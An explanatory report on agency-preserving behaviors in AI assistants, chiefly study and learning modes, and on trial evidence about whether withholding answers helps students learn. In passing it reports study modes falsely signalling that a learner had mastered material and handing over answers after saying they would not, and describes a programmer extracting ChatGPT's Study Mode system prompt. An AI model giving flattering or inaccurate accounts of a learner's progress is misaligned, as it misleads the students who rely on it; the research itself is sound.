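# Agency-Preserving Behaviors in AI Assistants and Whether Users Adopt Them

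## What agency-preserving behaviors are and how their adoption is measured

An agency-preserving behavior is something an AI assistant does to keep the user able to do a task or in charge of a decision, even if the work takes longer. The assistants include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, along with the tutors, coding tools and agents that developers build on the same kind of language model. They can complete a great deal of schoolwork and office work themselves, but some can also ask a student for the next step, explain the work they deliver, or wait for approval before making a purchase. Educators care about these behaviors because of what students learn. The behaviors are also relevant to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could lose influence over society step by step, without a single takeover, as AI replaces their labor and judgment. For either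 purpose, the behaviors have to work for the people who go along with them, and enough people have to go along with them when a faster option is available.

### One problem, four answers

An algebra problem in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, makes a convenient example. A rectangular garden is 3 meters longer than it is wide and covers 40 square meters. What are its dimensions? An assistant could reply in at least four ways:

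- It gives the finished answer: 5 meters by 8.
- It gives the answer and explains it. Call the width w. Then w(w + 3) = 40, so w² + 3w − 40 = 0, which factors into (w − 5)(w + 8) = 0. A width cannot be negative, so w is 5 and the length is 8.
- It offers a hint. It asks how the student might turn the description into an equation, and waits.
- It lays out options. The student could factor the equation, use the quadratic formula or try whole numbers; the assistant notes what each is good for and asks which one the student wants.

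The garden comes out the same size each time. What changes is how much of the work the student does, and which part.

The hint makes the student do the algebra, which is meant to protect skill by improving unaided performance, meaning how well a person does afterwards without the AI. The explanation may protect skill too, if the student reads it.

Offering options keeps the decision with the user. This matters little in algebra, where every method gives the same answer, but it is the main concern when someone asks whether to buy a particular stock. For that question, OpenAI recommends a reply that gives no verdict, mentions that broad index funds suit most people better, offers to set out the case for and against the stock, and asks how the user wants to proceed. OpenAI counts a bare refusal as a violation, so an assistant that leaves the choice to the user is still expected to help with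 it.

Agency also includes the practical ability to intervene, which means noticing that something is going wrong, stopping it and undoing it. A student can check "5 by 8" in a few seconds. Checking is much harder when the assistant is an agent, a system that takes actions such as booking travel or deleting files. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to get rid of old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends that the assistant show a list before it unsubscribes from anything, and archive messages instead of deleting them. The user can then still intervene, even if they have learned nothing about managing email and have left most of the sorting to the assistant.

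Losing a skill is different from being disempowered, and treating them as the same thing leads to bad arguments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that an exchange might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They deny that losing a skill is disempowering in itself. On their account, a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but gains satellite navigation has not lost power. They also describe someone who cares about a forest and is able to write a public comment about a plan to clear it, but is short of time and lets an AI draft the comment. If the draft doesn't reflect what the person thinks, their action has been distorted even though they still have the skill.

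This is a good reason not to count every instance of cognitive offloading (letting a tool do mental work one would otherwise do) as a loss. But Sharma and colleagues accept that this reasoning has a limit, because some skills are necessary for seeing a situation accurately or acting on one's own values. Checking an assistant's work is plausibly one of these skills, since a person who can no longer read a formula can still stop the assistant but will have a hard time knowing when to do so.

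### The main behaviors and what they ask of people

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by taking action in one's environment. It tests AI assistants for six behaviors: asking clarifying questions, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, correcting misinformation, not manipulating users' values, and maintaining social boundaries. The first three overlap with the table below, which adds behaviors that matter for explained work and for agents.

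| Behavior | What it asks of the user | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding with questions and hints | Attempt each step; put up with not having the answer yet | Skill |
| Explaining the work as well as doing it | Read the explanation and test it | Skill; ability to intervene |
| Asking clarifying questions | Supply what the request left out | Ownership of decisions |
| Laying out options | Compare them and choose | Ownership of decisions |
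| Leaving an important decision to the user | Decide, and live with having decided | Ownership of decisions |
| Pausing for approval within agreed limits | Set the limits; read each request before saying yes | Ability to intervene |
| Preferring reversible actions and recording them | Look at the record in time to undo a mistake | Ability to intervene |

Every behavior in the table requires something from the user, usually time and attention, so users may not adopt it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may know a request is ambiguous and still prefer a good guess to the delay of a clarifying question.

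In the learning test, an assistant starts with ten points. It loses seven for giving a final answer or complete solution and four for failing to ask guiding questions. Across 3,000 simulated requests, 25 language models showed low to moderate support for agency overall, with wide differences between developers and between behaviors. The simulated student in the learning test asks for guidance without a direct answer, so a high score shows that an assistant will guide someone who wants guidance. Simulated users cannot show how many real students want that guidance.

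### What developers say they aim for

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's governing text for Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept the forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code might not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude should simply write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is against their interest. The text also tells Claude not to foster excessive engagement and to respect the user's right to make decisions within their own life and purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude may object but should then try to fix it the user's way.

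The reflection standard is attractive because it ties the right amount of help to the user's own aims, but it is hard to apply. The assistant often sees only one conversation, and a student may endorse something late at night and regret it on the morning of the exam. An assistant that guesses too freely about such regrets becomes paternalistic, which Askell and colleagues also want it to avoid.

OpenAI's stated aim is to maximize users' autonomy and their ability to use and customize the tool, as far as is safe and feasible. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior. Autonomy here includes the freedom to take the finished answer. In the garden example, the model gives a guided hint only because a developer building a tutor for a ninth-grade class told it not to give solutions away. When the student tells the model to ignore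 its instructions and solve the problem, OpenAI's recommended reply keeps guiding, because a developer's instruction outranks a user's. The tutor protects the student's skill by overruling the student's request, so the aims in the table can conflict even within one short exchange.

OpenAI requires agents to work within a scope of autonomy that both the agent and the user understand. The scope specifies which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must pause. OpenAI also warns that if an agent asks for confirmation of trivial actions, users may fall into the habit of confirming everything. Any measure of approvals should account for this possibility.

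These passages come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers, false premises and clarity about the model's limits, but mention no change to the rules on autonomy. Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as the documents describe, so the documents are evidence of little beyond the companies' intentions.

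### Four stages of adoption

Adoption covers trying a behavior, using it when it matters, engaging with it substantively, and still using it later. For the student with the garden problem, the behavior is a study mode, meaning any setting in which a chatbot guides the user with questions and hints. Switching the mode on once out of curiosity counts as trying it. Using it when it matters means having it on when the homework is due and the student is stuck. Substantive engagement means proposing an equation, finding that it is wrong, and using a hint to fix it. Later use means going back to the mode the next month, after the novelty has worn off. A student can do some of these without the others, for example by working through a single problem with great care and never opening the mode again.

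Researchers and companies often have data on something easier to collect, and each easy measure fails in its own way.

User approval is a poor guide to whether an assistant preserves agency because people rate what they notice. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up at a rate above the baseline. Approval fell well below the baseline where there were signs that users had acted on the AI's moral verdicts or sent messages it had scripted, and these users often expressed regret. It stayed above the baseline where users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. These results show that a satisfied user can be worse off, but not that people dislike being guided. The data include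 only people who chose to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

A click alone does not show adoption. It may reflect curiosity, a teacher's instruction or an accident, and on an approval request it may be the reflex that OpenAI warns about. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a school trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the nonprofit learning site Khan Academy. Nearly every student tried it at least once, but most then went without it on most of the days they practiced.

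Message totals can mislead, because a student who types "4?", "6?" and "5?" sends three messages, while one who writes down the correct equation sends one. Most of the messages in the Khanmigo trial were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), a study of 10,000 student submissions, uses a better method. It measures the quality of a programming tutor's feedback separately from whether the student acted on the feedback and applied it correctly. This distinguishes good feedback that students use from good feedback that they ignore.

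Time spent has a similar weakness, and it can also mislead when the average covers only people who used the tool. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a trial in which students who used an AI tutoring platform spent about 13 minutes per session after school and almost 26 minutes in class. Sessions of that length are probably long enough to help, but most students in the trial barely used the platform, which an average session length does not show.

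### Effect sizes, and who counts

Trials of tutors usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), which express the change in the average score relative to the usual spread of scores. If a test has an SD of 100 points, an effect of 0.2 SD is 20 points. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. Researchers can use SDs to compare results from tests with different scales, but an effect of the same size may matter more on a national exam than on a narrow quiz.

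A report of an effect size should also state which users it applies to. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) examined the gains advertised by makers of online math programs. Khan Academy had reported a gain of 0.26 SD for students who used its practice software for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7 percent of students did. If the others gained nothing, the average gain was about 0.012 SD. Even the 0.26 SD is a doubtful measure of the software's effect, because students who practice faithfully tend to be more motivated to begin with and might have improved with pencil and paper.

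The intent-to-treat effect addresses both difficulties. It is the average effect of being *offered* something, including on people who never use it. Researchers choose by lottery who gets the offer, then compare everyone who got it with everyone who did not. The lottery makes the two groups similar in motivation, on average, and they stay similar because nobody is dropped from the comparison. In the Khanmigo trial, which ran for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, assignment to the program raised math scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. *One Click Away* reports an implied effect of up to 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. The smaller estimate is the relevant one for a school deciding whether to buy the program for everyone, though a parent whose child will certainly take part has some reason to consider the larger. Both estimates cover the whole program,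 including practice problems, and the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without the AI.

An invented example shows how quickly the two kinds of number separate. Suppose a company offers a study mode to 1,000 people. Of these, 400 notice it, 100 turn it on, 30 still use it after a month, and 15 of the 30 engage with it in substance. Suppose also that it improves those 15 people's unaided performance by 0.2 SD and does nothing for anybody else. The average gain across everyone offered the mode is then

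(15 × 0.2) ÷ 1,000 = 0.003 SD.

The company could truthfully report an average benefit of 0.2 SD among engaged users, 0.1 SD among those who stayed a month, or 0.03 SD among those who turned the mode on. Doubling the share of users who notice the mode would raise the overall average to 0.006 SD if the later proportions stayed the same. Doubling the benefit to each engaged user would have the same effect but is likely to be much harder.

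There is evidence against the strict assumption that partial use does nothing. Stanford's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) describes an analysis of about 200,000 Khan Academy students who averaged around six hours on the site in a year. Test scores rose roughly in line with use, with no minimum amount needed. This was not a randomized trial, two of its five researchers worked at Khan Academy, and the students used conventional practice software that predated the AI tutor. Still, it suggests that some of the 985 people outside the engaged group might gain a little. The researchers advised tracking the skills students master and paying less attention to their hours.

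An effect of 0.003 SD would also be almost impossible to detect. In a trial with 1,000 people offered the mode and 1,000 not offered it, the standard error (the margin of chance variation) is about 0.045 SD, fifteen times the effect. Detecting the effect reliably would take about 1.7 million people in each group. A disappointing trial result can therefore mean either that a behavior fails or that it works well for too few people to noticeably change the average.

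Average effects in standard deviations (SD) are better suited to measuring skill than the other benefits of agency-preserving behaviors. An approval step may be worthwhile even if it lets only one user in a thousand stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, but test scores would not show that benefit. That kind of protection is better measured by how often users catch a bad action rather than approve it.

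## How study and learning modes work

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a study mode within about four months in 2025. Anthropic was first, and its *Introducing Claude for Education* (April 2, 2025) describes a version of Claude for universities with a learning mode that guides students' reasoning and holds back the answers. Northeastern University, the London School of Economics and Champlain College signed campus-wide agreements. The mode worked inside Projects, where students save conversations about one assignment or topic. Anthropic later opened learning mode to all Claude users and made versions of it for programmers.

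ChatGPT's Study Mode followed on July 29. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says the company designed it for college students, but users on the free plan and most paid plans could turn it on that day. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) announced Google's version on August 6, along with a link that teachers could post for their classes.

Anthropic and Google both reported that students wanted something like a study mode. Drew Bent, who works on education at Anthropic, said students often worry that shortcuts will stunt their intellectual growth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*. Heymans writes that learners want to get from quick answers to deep understanding but don't always know how. We can't tell from either remark whether the same students would choose the slower route with an assignment due. The essayist Alan Jacobs, posting as ayjay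 (2025), called study mode "a mode no one will ever use" in *Introducing study mode*.

All three products were still available in 2026, though ChatGPT's was hard to find for a while. In May, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, noticed that Study Mode had disappeared from ChatGPT's menus, while Claude and Gemini had kept their learning modes. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Mollick the mode still worked for anyone who typed "/study" or "/learn". The Hacker News user smokel also noticed it was missing and hoped in *Tell HN* that it would return.

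Study mode has largely returned. OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, lists it as available worldwide on every plan and with every ChatGPT model. On the web, users type "@study" or open a menu and search for "study". This is quick for those who know the mode exists, but others are unlikely to find it by accident.

Google, by contrast, has put its mode in more places. On November 3, 2026, it announced that it was bringing Guided Learning to Google Classroom and Search (Phillips, 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning*). The Classroom release is worldwide, while the Search version is a pilot for selected schools in the United States (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*).

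### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a student brings the garden problem (a garden 3 meters longer than it is wide, with an area of 40 square meters) to a study mode. The following exchange is invented, but it uses steps the developers describe.

The assistant first has to find out what the student can already do. Someone who has never seen a quadratic equation needs a different lesson from someone who has forgotten how to factor one. ChatGPT may ask what the student knows, where they got stuck or what they would try next, and it can draw on earlier chats if the student allows it. OpenAI also advises students to give their level, the exact topic and any deadline in the first message, which leaves the assistant less to find out.

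Next it splits the problem into three parts: turning the description into an equation, solving the equation, and discarding the solution that makes no sense as a width. In its launch demonstration, Google gave the same physics homework to Gemini with and without Guided Learning. Ordinary Gemini produced all the information at once, while Guided Learning began by breaking the homework into steps.

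The assistant then asks one question and waits. Most students could attempt a narrow question like "If the width is w, how would you write the area?", but it completes a step of the algebra for them by calling the width w. One of Anthropic's sample questions is much broader: "How would you approach this problem?" A broad question reveals more about how the student is thinking, but it is also easier to answer with "no idea".

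Say the student replies w + (w + 3) = 40. The assistant has to notice that this is wrong and work out why. The student has added the two sides instead of multiplying them, perhaps because they have mixed up area and perimeter. Study modes can be good at catching errors like this. In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), a college writing teacher describes deliberately getting a scientific notation question wrong, writing 0.000084 as 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. Study Mode recognized the mistake and went through the correction in steps.

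A good hint addresses the cause of the error and leaves the next step to the student. The assistant could ask for the area of a garden measuring 2 meters by 5 and how the student found it. Telling the student to multiply the sides is a larger hint, and writing out w(w + 3) = 40 does this part of the problem for the student. If an assistant gives a larger hint whenever the student writes "I don't get it", the student can reach the full solution in a few messages without doing any algebra.

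The student eventually gets 5 by 8. They may have understood the method or tried whole numbers until a pair worked. To check, the assistant can ask what the equation's other solution was and why it doesn't count. A student who solved the equation will remember −8 and know that a width can't be negative, while one who guessed won't know there was a second solution.

A study mode must also either give or withhold the answer when a student asks for it outright. Study Mode is more willing to give it than the ninth-grade tutor in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which keeps guiding the student. OpenAI acknowledges that Study Mode sometimes gives a direct answer, and suggests that users who would prefer a hint ask for one. A student who wants the answer withheld may therefore have to say so, possibly more than once.

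### Instructions and training

A developer can get a language model to behave this way by giving it instructions or by training it. The instructions, called a system prompt, are text the model receives before the user's first message. The training is usually fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a finished model further on examples of teaching. This adjusts the internal numbers that determine the model's replies.

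At launch, OpenAI's Study Mode consisted only of instructions to the model. Teachers, scientists and specialists in pedagogy helped write these instructions, which tell the model to encourage participation, manage how much the student has to take in at once, prompt reflection and give useful feedback. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison tried several ways of getting ChatGPT to reveal the instructions (Willison, *OpenAI*, 2025). Each attempt produced the same text, so he concluded that it was probably the real prompt.

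OpenAI chose instructions because they are quick to write and change. It accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" as a tradeoff, and planned to train the intended behavior into its main models once it had learned what worked.

*TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) gives a plausible explanation for the inconsistency. Developers train general assistants on the judgments of people who prefer complete replies and short conversations, whereas a good tutor holds back the answer so that the student tries first. The instructions therefore have to work against habits that the model acquired in training. Perczel and colleagues also suspect that instructions have less effect as a conversation grows, because they make up a smaller share of the text the model is working from.

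Perczel and Chow's evidence comes partly from their own failure to get an AI tutor to follow instructions reliably. They run Polygence, which pairs students with human tutors for research projects. In early 2024 Polygence built an AI tutor called PolyPilot by writing instructions for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. PolyPilot divided a student's project into five stages, each with its own prompt. The prompts soon grew to between 500 and 1,000 words as the team added rules for new situations, and GPT-4 could not follow them all. The team broke the stages into smaller ones with prompts of 200 to 300 words, which helped somewhat, and later had human tutors check students' progress. Simple requests, such as varying the number of questions or avoiding long blocks of text, still worked only some of the time.

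The 71 students who used PolyPilot wrote about 10 percent of the words in their conversations with it, so they were mostly reading. Students with Polygence's human tutors contributed about 30 percent. Part of that gap could come from typing, since the human sessions were spoken.

Google formed a team in 2022 to work on AI for learning. Heymans reports that better prompting "wasn't enough to create a meaningful learning tool". The team built LearnLM, a family of models fine-tuned for teaching, and Google then added LearnLM's abilities to Gemini 2.5, the model behind Guided Learning at launch.

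Perczel and colleagues report that Google hired people to play students to create training data, but their conversations were too noisy to use. The team had more success with artificial dialogues produced under the guidance of education experts. A model trained on these did better on tests of guiding students to an answer, keeping them engaged and identifying misconceptions.

The LearnLM team later stopped trying to train the model in one ideal tutoring style, which it had found "prohibitively difficult" to define, and instead trained it to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer supplies. Another reason for the change was that a fine-tuned model falls behind whenever a better general model comes out, and the fine-tuning has to be redone. Guided Learning thus relies on both training and instructions, with the training making the model better at following instructions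 about how to teach.

Perczel and colleagues still prefer training on real lessons. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on material from 100,000 hours of Polygence tutoring and called the result TeachLM. They tested it in conversations with a second model, which they had trained to imitate Polygence's students. The simulated student's share of the words doubled, and conversations had 50 percent more turns. The table shows the baseline for these improvements, comparing human tutors with models that had neither a study mode nor extra training.

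| Measure | Human tutors | Most ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | About 30% | 5–15% |
| Words each time the tutor speaks | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions each time the tutor asks any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the conversation winds up | 150–160 | 30–80 |

These measures assess style, and a model could score well on all of them while teaching badly, as Perczel and colleagues acknowledge. In a classroom trial of LearnLM, Google examined the separate question of whether students learn more from a tutor trained for teaching.

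Their data also show that even a well-written prompt that produces good tutoring with one model may do worse with its successor, even if the successor is more capable in general. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o asked about 1.3 questions at a time, close to the human figure, but several later OpenAI models, including GPT-5, went back to asking three or four. Study Mode is exposed to this problem because it has to work with every model in ChatGPT.

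### Where the modes break

Two hands-on tests show how far the products fell short of the garden exchange. In what they call an informal assessment, published in October 2025, Perczel and colleagues held dozens of conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 in learning mode, GPT-5 in Study Mode and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Guided Learning, on subjects from quadratic equations to Latin to black holes. They typed everything by hand because the companies did not offer the modes in a form that outside software could test. The teacher writing for Edutopia tried only ChatGPT's Study Mode and published the results in February 2026 without naming the model version.

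All three modes spent almost no time on the first step, finding out what the learner knew or wanted. When one did ask, Perczel and colleagues saw little sign that the reply affected what came next. Edutopia's teacher told Study Mode about an upcoming high school test on photosynthesis. It asked a multiple-choice question, with four options, about which molecule absorbs light, and did not move on to the chemical reactions unless the teacher asked for harder questions. After the teacher mentioned a test, it also concentrated on what might come up in one, at the expense of the ideas a student would need to answer the questions.

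The photosynthesis question is also typical in form. Perczel and colleagues found that all three modes tended to offer a choice of about three replies where a human tutor would ask an open question. Multiple choice is easy to answer on a phone and may be good enough for recalling a fact, but it works badly when the student is supposed to be forming a view. Edutopia's teacher asked for help with an essay on whether social media is good or bad for society and chose to argue that it is bad. Study Mode listed common criticisms to pick from instead of asking why, then supplied a thesis sentence with three blanks for the reasons.

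In the essay, Study Mode began by stating that it would not write the paper. But when the teacher submitted a clumsy opening paragraph, it offered a fair critique and then a polished rewrite, labeled as an example, that a student could paste straight into the assignment. Perczel and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5 in Study Mode gave answers "with minimal prompting". When the tester seemed confused, Claude and Gemini reworded the same explanation, several times if necessary, and made little effort to find out what the confusion was about.

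False signals of mastery are probably worse for a learner than being given the answer. In several of the Edutopia sessions, Study Mode implied that the teacher had mastered material when they clearly had not. Students who copy an answer at least know they copied it, but a student wrongly told that they understand photosynthesis has a reason to stop studying and may not discover the problem until the exam.

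All three modes also wrote too much, though less than the same models did without them, and Perczel and colleagues found that the problem got worse as a conversation went on. Edutopia's teacher asked a question about calculus and received the equivalent of two pages of dense textbook prose. Asking Study Mode to slow down helped, but students have to know they are lost before they can ask, and beginners are often poor judges of that.

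The teacher concluded that Study Mode worked best for specific questions but was not much better than standard ChatGPT, and would not yet recommend it to college writing students.

Adults played the students in these tests, and Perczel and colleagues note that even experts, including the three of them, imitate students poorly. Polygence also has a commercial interest in showing that its rivals' tutors are rudimentary. The findings on ChatGPT are still fairly credible, because Edutopia's teacher, who had no such interest, found much the same faults four months later. The findings on Claude and Gemini rest on one informal test.

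The models in the October test are also more than a year old. Newer ones are likely to be better at following long instructions and diagnosing errors. Wordiness and a tendency to supply the answer may persist even in more capable models, because they come from what developers reward in training. It is therefore unclear which of these faults remain in today's modes.

### Leaving the mode

Users can leave a study mode however well it works. OpenAI advertised that users could turn Study Mode on and off during a conversation as one of its main features. On the current website, a user turns it off by putting the cursor next to the word "Study" in the message box and pressing Backspace. They can then ask for the dimensions of the garden and get them. They can also open a new chat or paste the problem into a different chatbot.

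The mode is therefore a weak form of commitment. A student who turns it on intending to learn can turn it off later with a single key. This respects the user's autonomy, since an adult who has just remembered how to factor should not have to sit through the rest of the lesson. But withholding answers protects skill only while the student is willing to go without them. An assistant that is too strict may lead students to turn the mode off, so a developer who wants to strengthen it has to consider how many will keep using it.

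Some people use Study Mode without having chosen it. A university that uses ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for institutions, can require Study Mode in ordinary conversations, and parents can schedule hours when new chats on a linked teenager's account start in it. Neither setting applies to Projects or to GPTs, the customized versions of the chatbot that users build and share.

The same gap also affects students who want to use Study Mode. It doesn't work in Projects, so a student who keeps a semester's notes in a project has to start a regular chat and re-upload whatever they need. Anthropic's original learning mode worked inside Projects, where the course material already was.

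### What the developers publish about use

Developers can see how often users leave these modes, but outsiders mostly can't. Public figures on how many users turn the modes on, or come back to them, are also hard to find. The launch announcements for Google's Guided Learning and OpenAI's Study Mode include none.

The companies do publish broader numbers. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. These categories are so wide that they would include a teenager who pastes in a worksheet and copies out the answers, so the figure cannot be used to estimate Study Mode's use, even roughly.

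OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announced a version of the chatbot for users under 18, refers to "promising gains in student performance" from the company's early evaluation of tools like Study Mode. It gives no figure for these gains and does not specify whether they cover everyone offered the tools or only those who used them.

OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from October 2026, is the most relevant release so far. In it, the company set out to share early progress on the teen version, including how teenagers use its learning tools. However, OpenAI places teenagers in that version automatically and can redirect them to Study Mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on homework. Their behavior is therefore a poor guide to that of adults, who have to search a menu for the mode and can remove it with one keystroke.

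The developers could produce better numbers from records they probably already have. They could report the share of users who ever switch the mode on, the share of homework-like conversations that happen in it, and the share of first-time users who return to it after a month. They could also count how often students leave the mode partway through a problem and ask the same question in an ordinary chat a minute later. Substantive engagement is harder to measure because someone has to judge whether the student's replies contain any thinking, but researchers have already made similar judgments about conversations from school tutoring programs.

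## Whether withholding answers improves unaided performance

A study mode that retains its users has little value if they learn no more from it than from direct answers. The cleanest test would give two groups the same tutor, let it answer freely for one group and only give hints to the other, and examine both groups later without AI. Researchers have rarely run exactly this test. Most trials compare an AI tutor with a textbook, a class or a human tutor, so they can show that the tutor as a whole works, but not how much of the effect comes from withholding answers.

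### Open and guardrailed GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

The best-known trial comes fairly close to testing whether withholding answers improves unaided performance. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at one large school. In the fall of 2023, each class had four 90-minute math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took a closed-book exam with closely matching problems.

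The classes differed only in what students could use during the practice period. One group had textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give step-by-step hints and withhold the answer. The table uses the estimates in the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, converted to scores out of 100.

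| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base, the open chatbot, scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group in practice but 17 percent lower on the exam, a loss of about 0.2 SD. Students with GPT Tutor, which had guardrails, scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice and about the same on the exam. The guardrails removed the harm done by the open chatbot but did not improve learning over a textbook, and the estimate is precise enough to make a gain of more than about 0.08 SD unlikely.

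Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes, whereas GPT Base had to work the problems out. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", the students' most common message, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Its wrong answers could therefore have caused the harm.

Bastani and colleagues checked whether GPT Base's errors had misled students by matching each exam problem with its practice counterpart. If they had, exam scores should have dropped most on the problems that GPT Base most often got wrong. Logical errors, by far the more common kind, cut practice scores heavily but had no detectable further effect on exam scores. Arithmetic errors may have lowered exam scores slightly. The researchers concluded that students had mainly taken GPT Base's answers without thinking through the problems. Practice scores counted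 toward grades, as homework usually does, which gave students a reason to do this.

Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less than others, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. This is a problem for adoption because students choosing between the two tools could not rely on their own impression of which one was teaching them more.

Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said they had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering" (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). A better tutor might have produced a gain. Several later trials did find gains, though they compared different things.

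### Trials that favor AI tutors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) describes a seven-week trial on Eedi's math platform with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a prewritten hint or a chat. Some chats were with a human tutor. In others, LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, drafted the messages, and a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it. The teachers approved about 74 percent of the drafts without edits.

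LearnLM's instructions called for Socratic tutoring, in which the tutor uses questions to lead the learner to the answer and withholds or delays giving it. Straight after the help, 93 percent of students in LearnLM chats corrected their mistake, compared with 91 percent of those with a human tutor and 65 percent of those who had read a hint. A harder test was the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic. Students answered it correctly 66.2 percent of the time after a LearnLM chat, 60.7 percent after a human one and 56.2 percent after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so it probably did better, but the data are also compatible with a small disadvantage.

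This result does not apply to a student alone with a chatbot. When the teachers changed LearnLM's drafts, 44 percent of their edits adjusted the pace, usually because the student had lost patience with the questions. One tutor described LearnLM continuing to "dig a little deeper" while the child, who had the answer, asked to go. Without supervision the questions would have continued, and some students would presumably have stopped replying. The trial also had no group that was simply given the answer, since even the prewritten hints prompted students to reflect. It therefore provides better evidence for using conversation instead of fixed hints than for withholding answers.

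Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) report another favorable result in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a randomized trial in a Harvard physics course. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* summarizes the trial as finding that students learned more in less time from the AI tutor than from an active-learning class, and reported more engagement and motivation. An active-learning class is a demanding comparison because students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. But the trial had no group whose AI tutor gave answers on request. Students could have learned more because a tutor lets them go at their own speed and ask as many questions as they like, whether or not it withholds answers.

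The same difficulty affects a much larger trial. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science and mathematics, and randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or a term later. The researchers included Hamsa Bastani and Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish trial. Across 7,200 students, scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Weighting each class equally gave an increase of 0.26 SD.

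Most of these instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. They also built tools for exam practice, simulations and role-play, and the average class's tools served three teaching purposes. The trial was too small to separate the effects of these designs. Withholding answers also didn't always work. One professor changed the prompt several times, but the chatbot still gave away answers to discussion questions.

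Smaller studies leave a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that Medly, an AI tutoring platform, raised science scores by 0.33 SD compared with usual revision among students preparing for GCSEs, the exams English students take at about 16. But 31 percent of students who took the first test missed the last one, and more of them were in the control group. *Structured AI Socratic Homework in Higher Education* (Zabelina, 2026) found that a university class with Socratic homework did about as well on exams as the previous semester's class, which had used a publisher's homework platform. The estimated difference was 0.26 SD in favor of the AI, but the students were not randomly assigned.

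### Guiding compared with explaining

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested this more directly in *Turning Errors into Successes*. They recruited 400 American adults who had failed to write an equation for a fenced enclosure, a problem much like the garden one. Each participant practiced on three new fence problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation, a second saw the equation with a general explanation, and a third saw that explanation plus an AI-written account of their own mistake. A fourth group instead chatted with a Socratic tutor running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, with no human reviewing its messages.

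In one chat, the participant had to write an equation for a yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate, and wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter of the yard if it had no gate. The participant gave 2x + 2y, then removed a whole side to make room for the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate really took up the entire side, and the participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Participants corrected 64 percent of their errors this way. The tutor gave the equation to anyone who had not found it after six replies.

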